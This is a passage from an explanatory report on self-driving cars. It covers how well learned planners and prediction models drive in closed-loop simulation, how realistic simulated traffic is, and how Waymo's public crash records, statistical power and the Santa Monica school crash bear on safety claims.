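This would break HUGSIM's limit on how abruptly acceleration may change. In VaVAM's plans, 44% of the points broke at least one such limit, mostly in the middle of the plan. Zhang and colleagues wrote a program that keeps the end of the plan and the car's recent path fixed and smooths the points between them. These are the results on the 34 scenes:

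| System | Change in average distance from the human path | Points breaking a limit | Driving score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaVAM | 3 cm closer | 44% → 0% | 23.1 → 39.6 |
| UniAD | 3 cm further away | 16% → 0% | 27.8 → 37.3 |

Changes of 3 centimetres in the average came with gains of 16.5 and 9.5 points. Individual points along a path may have moved further, because movements towards and away from the human path cancel out in the average.

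Much of VaVAM's gain probably came from comfort, which is part of the HUGSIM score. On the full test of 185 scenes, its comfort score rose from 14 to 97, while its collision-avoidance score rose only from 52 to 54. For two other systems, LTF and VAD, the collision-avoidance score fell by 6 and 3 points, although their overall scores improved. In a second simulator, which doesn't score comfort, VaVAM's result still rose from 11.0 to 24.5. The share of scenes in which it caused a collision fell from 18.0% to 15.2%, but it left the road slightly more often.

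### Larger models and practice in simulation

Waymo's study of scale found a much closer link between forecasting and driving. Baniodeh and colleagues briefly retrained their forecasting models to plan the car's own path along a given route. Each model then drove 30-second scenarios among a mixture of replayed and learned road users. Every tenth of a second, it generated 128 possible paths and followed the start of one typical of the set, with an adjustment for progress. As the computation used in the original training grew, the number of failed scenarios fell along a curve much like the one for forecasting error.

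Baniodeh and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed this link because they compared models with different designs, sizes and training methods. Their own models differed only in scale. This could explain why better forecasting helped at Waymo but not in the 2023 experiment, where the models ranged from simple formulas to neural networks.

The study's definition of failure also makes a link between better prediction and better driving more likely. A scenario counted as a failure if the car caused a collision, or if it made much more or less progress than the human driver had. A model that imitates human drivers more closely will do better on such a test almost by definition. The study doesn't report collisions separately, so we can't tell how much safety improved.

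Yadav and Meisen tried to improve driving by changing how a model trains. Their model forecasts the car's own path, which the car then follows. During training, the model drives along its forecast for two seconds at a time, ends up slightly off the recorded path, and has to find a way back. Some surrounding vehicles repeat their recorded movements, and others react to the car.

The table shows the share of six-second drives that ended in a collision, depending on how often the model updated its path. The Frankfurt recordings come from DeepScenario, a drone dataset, and show one dense intersection.

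| Recordings | Training | Every 2 seconds | Every second | Every half second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | Recordings only | 2.49% | 2.74% | 3.95% |
| nuScenes | With simulated driving | 2.18% | 2.00% | 3.10% |
| Frankfurt | Recordings only | 3.19% | 10.13% | 14.04% |
| Frankfurt | With simulated driving | 1.33% | 2.08% | 5.81% |

With updates every second, training in simulation cut collisions by 27.0% on nuScenes and 79.5% in Frankfurt. The model trained only on recordings got worse with frequent updates because each update started from a position that was slightly wrong in a way the recordings didn't include.

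About two-thirds of the improvement on nuScenes came from practice with replayed traffic and didn't require reactive traffic. With updates every second, the model that practised among replayed vehicles had a collision rate of 2.24%, compared with 2.10% for fully reactive traffic and 2.00% for the mixture. These rates are close enough that random variation could explain much of the difference between them.

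Yadav and Meisen also tested every version in replayed traffic so that errors by the simulated drivers wouldn't affect the scores. This makes the comparison consistent, but it can't show whether training with reactive drivers makes a car any better at negotiating a merge with them.

### Does removing the prediction stage remove the problem?

Without a separate prediction stage, a system can't lose information between prediction and planning. Some evidence suggests that this approach works. Waymo's retrained models output only the car's own path, with no forecasts of other road users, and the larger ones failed less often. On Bench2Drive, the jointly trained UniAD completed 16% of routes without an infraction, and the much newer SparseDriveV2 completed 70%. But neither comparison tested the same system with and without a prediction stage.

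In HUGSIM, the results don't clearly favour either design. UniAD and VAD are trained as a whole but still forecast other road users' movements as an intermediate step. Before any smoothing, UniAD had the best score for avoiding collisions, at 69, while VAD scored 55 and VaVAM 52. DrivoR scored 63 and had the best overall result. These systems differ in many other ways, so we can't attribute the gaps in their scores to prediction.

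The evidence that the failure itself remains is better. Smoothing VaVAM's plans raised its driving score by 36.2 points in easy scenes and 16.1 in medium ones, but by only 1.2 in hard scenes and 2.7 in extreme ones, where some drivers are aggressive or try to cause a collision. Zhang and colleagues explain that smoothing can't add a stop that the system didn't plan. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) lists similar problems with learned planners in general, which stall, move towards predicted conflicts, and brake or accelerate abruptly.

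Good scores on recorded driving can hide these weaknesses. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which a simple network achieved state-of-the-art accuracy on nuScenes using only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no information about other road users. This worked because a car usually keeps moving roughly as it was.

With a separate prediction stage, engineers can at least find out which part failed. *Closing the Loop* includes an "oracle" that gives the planner everyone's true future movements. If the car still crashes with perfect forecasts, the planner is at fault. If it no longer crashes, the forecasts were. (This works only in replayed traffic, because when other drivers react to the car, there is no single true future to supply.)

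Engineers can't make that substitution in VaVAM. They can see in its output that a path is too jerky to follow. But if the path leads into another car, the output doesn't show whether the network failed to detect the car, predicted it would move away or accepted too small a gap. Engineers could remove the other car from the simulated scene and check whether the planned path changes. If it does, the network was responding to the car, but engineers still won't know what it predicted the car would do.

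Removing the prediction stage has changed where errors occur and made them harder to trace. None of these studies directly compared systems with and without it, so it is still unclear whether removing it also makes errors less common.

### How realistic are the simulated drivers?

All these results depend on simulated people behaving like real ones. An aggressive car will look safe if the simulated people give way too readily, and a reasonable car will look dangerous if they never give way.

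The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge measures realism by starting many simulations from the same recorded moment. It then checks how probable the real road users' behaviour was among the simulated outcomes. Song and colleagues, who use similar calculations to train UniMotion, average the logarithms of these probabilities:

realism = exp[(1/*T*) Σ ln *q*ₜ]

where *q*ₜ is the probability that the simulations gave to what really happened at moment *t*, and *T* is the number of moments. The challenge combines separate scores for movement (such as speed and acceleration), for interaction between road users, and for how they relate to the road. UniTFormer, one of the 2025 entries, scored 0.49 for movement, 0.80 for interaction and 0.91 for the road, with an overall score of 0.78. Even a perfect simulator wouldn't score 1, because real drivers vary and the recording shows only one of the things they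 might have done.

A simulator can score high on realism and still have a serious flaw. Suppose 1% of real drivers fail to react when a car merges in front of them. One simulator reproduces this rate exactly, and another lowers it to 0.1%. Under the formula above, the first scores 0.95, only slightly higher than the second's 0.93. But a car that relied on others to brake would crash ten times as often in the first.

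Training can make this worse. Song and colleagues reward their simulated road users for avoiding collisions, which should stop them from driving through one another but may also make them unusually good at avoiding a badly driven test car. HUGSIM's aggressive drivers have the opposite problem because they try to hit the car. They are useful for finding weaknesses, but the resulting collision rate can't be converted into a rate for ordinary streets.

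Simulated drivers can also get less realistic as a simulation goes on. In Yadav and Meisen's experiment, training with fully reactive traffic reduced collisions in the first second by more than 23% compared with training with replayed traffic, but replayed traffic gave better results in the last two seconds. Yadav and Meisen suspect that the reactive vehicles drifted or became passive over six seconds, while the replayed ones kept driving as assertively as real people. The reactive vehicles were also given a hint about where the real driver had gone, so vehicles without that hint might drift sooner.

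A harder problem is that realism scores apply only to recorded situations. When a test car does something no human driver did, such as stopping halfway across a junction, no recording shows how people would respond. Closed-loop tests are most useful in these situations. The simulated drivers may also have learned from the same recordings as the prediction model. If both learned that people nearly always make room, because the recorded drivers mostly merged after someone had let them in, the simulated drivers will make room too, and the model's mistaken prediction will look correct.

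To check for this, a company could count how often real drivers braked, held their speed or swerved when one of its self-driving cars merged in front of them, then recreate those merges in its simulator and count the simulated drivers' reactions. The real-world recordings would have to come from its self-driving cars, since people may treat a robotaxi differently from a human driver.

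## Crash records: what public roads show

Crash records from public roads involve real drivers, so they avoid the problem of unrealistic simulated traffic. Waymo has the longest driverless record, with 271.3 million miles by its own count through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. US rules don't require companies to publish their mileage, but Waymo does, so researchers can calculate its crash rates.

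### A review of 78 serious crashes

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviews crash reports that Waymo filed with NHTSA between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026. It focuses on 78 crashes that involved a driverless Waymo and caused an injury or set off an airbag.

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Someone hit a stopped or yielding Waymo from behind | 35 |
| Someone hit a moving Waymo from behind | 13 |
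| Someone hit a stopped Waymo from another direction | 12 |
| Someone hit a moving Waymo from another direction | 12 |
| Other vehicles crashed without touching the Waymo | 2 |
| Responsibility was mixed or unclear | 4 |

Rear impacts account for 48 of the 78 crashes (62%). In 24 of those, the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light, so better prediction could hardly have helped.

Waymo's behaviour may have contributed to some of the other crashes. In October 2025, a routing error sent a car that wasn't approved for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right lane, just past an entrance ramp. Four vehicles got round it, but after more than two minutes an SUV trying to pass it collided with a pickup. Neither vehicle touched the Waymo, but the pickup broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet.

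In Phoenix, a Waymo braked and changed lanes for a dog, and the vehicle behind hit it. In Palo Alto, another Waymo stopped in a crosswalk during a right turn to yield to a cyclist who was crossing against a red light, and the cyclist rode into its side. A third Waymo stopped for a "potential nearby emergency vehicle" that may not have existed, and someone ran into the back of it. In Scottsdale, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes.

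Understanding AI concluded that Waymo's mistakes almost always involved too much caution. The exception was a collision with a child in Santa Monica, the only case it found in which a moving Waymo hit someone and could plausibly be partly responsible.

The review relies on descriptions that Waymo wrote. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that such narratives can mislead a reader about who hit whom. Jang had a language model read the narratives from every company that reports to NHTSA. In 26 crashes, the contact points recorded separately on the form indicated that the self-driving car had hit the other vehicle, but the model's reading matched in only seven. A careful reporter may do better than the model, and a rear impact at a red light is hard to misdescribe, but there is more reason to doubt the descriptions of unclear crashes, where the wording matters most.

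### Waymo and human drivers

Waymo compares its number of crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. It takes the human rates from police reports and traffic volumes in the same counties, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. The table shows crashes that injured anyone, regardless of fault. The ranges in the last column are calculated from Waymo's counts and reflect only random variation in those counts.

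| Crash type | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

These are the company's own figures, but it publishes the report numbers and mileage behind them so others can check them. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, used the same approach and covered 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that the study found reductions of 96% for crashes at intersections and 82% for those involving cyclists and motorcyclists. The results have barely changed since then, although the mileage is now nearly five times as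 high.

The human benchmark is less certain than the ranges suggest because it depends on an estimate of unreported crashes. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police and raises the human rate accordingly. With this adjustment, human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles across all crash types, compared with 0.67 for Waymo, an 82% reduction. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74%.

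The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared federal crash reports on self-driving cars with police-reported crashes of human drivers. They judged that an ordinary person would have reported only 22% of the robotaxi crashes to the police, and used those for the comparison. Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

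That figure is based on 64 Waymo crashes. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. The Austin result is unreliable because, Collision Repair Mag reports, the researchers had only about 555,000 Waymo miles there, enough for two or three crashes at the average human rate. In San Francisco, Waymo claims a much larger reduction, 90% fewer injury crashes. The IIHS figure includes crashes that only damaged property and covers an earlier period, so the two can both be right. For injury crashes in all four cities together, IIHS found an 81% reduction, almost the same as Waymo's figure.

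About half of the driverless cars that crashed had nobody inside, so fewer people could have been hurt. Jang calculated that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference in how often robotaxi and human crashes cause injuries. They can't explain most of Waymo's advantage, though, because its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle also fell by 82%.

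Unnecessary braking would show up in the rear-end figure. Human drivers hit the car ahead as often as they are hit from behind, since every rear-end crash has one driver in each position. Jang found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, self-driving cars hit someone only 12 times for every 100 times that someone hit them. If that ratio applies to Waymo's 88 rear-end injury crashes, someone else hit the Waymo in about 79 of them. Human drivers would have been hit from behind in about half of their 169, or 85.

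By this rough calculation, people run into the back of a Waymo almost as often as they run into the back of anyone else. Nearly all of the 48% reduction comes from Waymos rarely hitting the car ahead. (Jang's ratio covers several companies from 2021 to 2024, so it may not fit Waymo's recent driving exactly.)

Jang found no sign that abrupt braking was causing rear impacts, because the self-driving cars in rear-end crashes were stationary no more often than human-driven ones. But this comparison would not detect crashes in which a car brakes hard and is still moving when the vehicle behind hits it, as in the motorcycle crashes involving Zoox vehicles that NHTSA investigated.

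### Why few crashes don't prove good prediction

A prediction error usually becomes a crash only if nobody corrects it in time. Suppose two companies' cars each make 100,000 merges, and the first company's cars misjudge 100 of them while the second's misjudge 1,000 (the numbers are invented). The second company operates on slower streets, where other drivers have more time to react and prevent 99% of the collisions, compared with 90% around the first company's cars. Both companies have ten crashes, although the second makes ten times as many prediction errors.

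Crash counts also omit mistakes that don't cause a crash. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), Waymo told NHTSA about 11 incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November 2026. None caused a collision. The California DMV nevertheless barred Waymo from the state's freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Hatlestad's advocacy article *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* (2026).

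In Austin that January, a Waymo stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Nobody was crossing in front of it, so this incident also does not appear in the crash figures.

Legal fault is also a poor guide to what caused a crash. The driver behind is usually at fault in a rear-end crash, even if the car ahead braked for a hazard that its software had falsely detected. On US 101, the SUV driver made the final mistake, but the Waymo had created the obstacle. Waymo's comparison would exclude that crash because it counts only collisions in which something touches the Waymo. This rule is reasonable because police data on human drivers doesn't list untouched vehicles either, but it leaves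 out a kind of harm that badly placed robotaxis can cause.

Insurance claims come closer to measuring responsibility, since other people claim against Waymo only when they think its car was liable. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo, which covered 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Against drivers of the newest cars, which have modern safety aids, the reductions were still 86% and 90%, so Waymo's good record is unlikely to be mainly due to comparing new cars with old ones.

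Waymo also chooses where its cars drive and when they stop driving. Its benchmark adjusts for location but not for time of day, and its main cities get little snow. Matthew Raifman, who studies self-driving cars at UC Berkeley, told the Los Angeles Times that the cars are likely much safer than human drivers in most conditions, but only "within the context of where the AVs are allowed to operate today" (*L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes*, 2026).

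The intersection results are the best evidence in these records that Waymo handles other drivers well. If its cars often misjudged oncoming traffic, they would be very unlikely to have had only 15 injury crashes in 271 million miles. Jang's comparison also supports this. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, like Cruise's on Geary Boulevard, made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, at 23–46% of the human share. But a company can also avoid these crashes by routing its cars away from unprotected left turns or making them wait for very large gaps, so that they don't need to predict other drivers as accurately.

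### How many miles a comparison needs

Waymo had nine head-on crashes that set off an airbag, compared with 13 expected from human drivers. That is 31% fewer, but the difference isn't statistically significant. If Waymo's true rate were the same as the human rate, it would still have nine or fewer such crashes about one time in six.

We can estimate how many miles it would take to be sure. If human drivers would have *N* crashes over some distance, chance alone typically moves the count up or down by about √*N*. For a difference to be significant at the usual 95% level, it has to be about 1.96 times that large. If *r* is Waymo's crash rate divided by the human rate, the expected difference is *N*(1 − *r*), so the comparison needs

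*N* = (1.96 / (1 − *r*))²

For head-on crashes, *r* is 9/13, or 0.69, and *N* is about 41. Human drivers would have one of these crashes every 21 million miles, so Waymo would need roughly 850 million miles. Even then, random variation would hide the difference about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would take about 1.6 billion miles.

Waymo added about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace, it would take nearly three years to reach 850 million, and the result would be an average across many software versions, some long retired.

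A large difference in a common type of crash shows up much sooner. For injury crashes at intersections, where Waymo's rate is 96% lower, the formula gives an *N* of about 4, which takes only about 3 million miles. (It is less accurate for such small numbers.)

A reduction in deaths is much harder to show. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US death rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles. At a rate of 1.25, showing a 20% improvement would take about 7.7 billion miles. The national rate includes freeways and country roads, so the rate for the streets Waymo drives on would differ. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to report deaths separately. The Los Angeles Times describes three fatal crashes that involved a Waymo, none of which appeared to be the Waymo's fault.

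### The child in Santa Monica

Because rare crashes take so long to compare statistically, companies also examine individual crashes, where they can check whether an attentive human driver would have avoided the collision. Waymo's model of such a driver is called NIEON ("non-impaired with eyes on the conflict"). Models of this kind estimate when a driver could first have noticed the hazard, add a human reaction time, and simulate the braking or steering that follows.

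Waymo compared its system with a human driver after one of its cars hit a nine-year-old girl near a Santa Monica elementary school on 23 January 2026. The company said that its system "immediately detected" the child and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026). Waymo cited a "peer-reviewed model" of a fully attentive driver to argue that a person could not have slowed the car as much.

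That may be true and still leave out the most important question. Suppose a child steps out 6 metres ahead, and both the robotaxi and a human driver can brake at 7 metres per second squared. (The distance, braking and delays here are invented.)

| | Speed when the child appears | Delay before braking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi | 17 mph | 0.3 seconds | Hits the child at about 5 mph |
| Attentive driver | 17 mph | 0.7 seconds | Hits the child at about 16 mph |
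| Attentive driver who has slowed down | 10 mph | 0.7 seconds | Stops 1.4 metres short |

Comparing the robotaxi with a reference driver who starts at the same speed tests how well it reacts, but not how well it anticipated the danger. The robotaxi easily outperforms that driver. But a driver who had slowed down because children might be hidden between the cars avoids the collision altogether, despite reacting more slowly than the robotaxi.

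There was good reason to expect children near the car. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reports that the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school, at about 8:30 a.m. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV ahead. She reported minor injuries and didn't need an ambulance.

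The NTSB's preliminary findings confirm that the car was travelling at 17 mph and braked. They don't include the speed at impact, the moment of detection, or an assessment of Waymo's claim about a human driver. The board hasn't yet determined the probable cause.

The speed limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone ended about 40 feet (12 metres) before that point. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) infers that the car had probably been speeding moments earlier. Investigators would need the car's speed log to check this, because a car leaving the zone at 15 mph could have reached 17 mph with ordinary acceleration before it began to brake.

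In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA says it will examine whether the car used appropriate caution, given the time of day and the children nearby. The car could have allowed for a child it couldn't yet see, as with the cyclist hidden behind a truck in San Francisco.

### What crash reports leave out

NHTSA's Standing General Order covers crashes in which the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, as Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements* explains. Companies must report those that kill someone, send someone to hospital, involve a vulnerable road user, deploy an airbag or cause property damage above a threshold.

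The form records injuries, airbags, towing, how each vehicle was moving and where they made contact, followed by the company's narrative. Jang found that the narrative left out the airbag deployment in at least 20 of 112 crashes where the form recorded one. Companies may also redact information, and Understanding AI says that Tesla redacts almost everything important.

Changes to the crash-reporting rules make trends hard to interpret. Until an amendment in 2025, companies had to report even a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot, according to IIHS. The Los Angeles Times found that Waymo's reported crashes fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. Some of that drop probably comes from the higher reporting threshold rather than better driving.

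Outside investigators would need the car's internal record of about the last ten seconds before a crash to tell what kind of error caused it. The record would have to include the detections, tracks and forecasts for every relevant road user, with the forecasts' probabilities, and the plans the car considered. Investigators would also need an accurate reconstruction of where everyone really was.

| What the record shows | Likely error |
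|---|---|
| The car had no track of the other road user, or had their position or speed wrong | Perception or tracking |
| The track was right, but the forecast gave almost no weight to what the person then did | Prediction |
| The forecast gave that outcome a substantial probability, but the car chose a path that left no room for it | Planning |

The NTSB's account of the Tempe crash included much of this information. Avride's filings include none of it, so its lane-change crashes are consistent with all three rows. Even a full record of one crash can't show whether the forecasts were calibrated. Checking calibration requires forecasts from many similar encounters. Most of those encounters end without a crash, and no company has to report them.

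Recall reports sometimes explain causes that crash tables leave out. AutoSpies' account of Waymo's recall filing describes a May 2026 crash that a crash table would list only as a collision at an intersection. An officer directing traffic signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did. Passing vehicles then blocked its view of the officer, and it moved forward and collided.

NHTSA (2026) told Congress that it is studying recorders that would log a trip independently of the company's software. Such a recorder could show where other vehicles were and how fast they were moving, so investigators could check the car's perception against it. They would still need the company's own logs to find out what the software had expected those vehicles to do.
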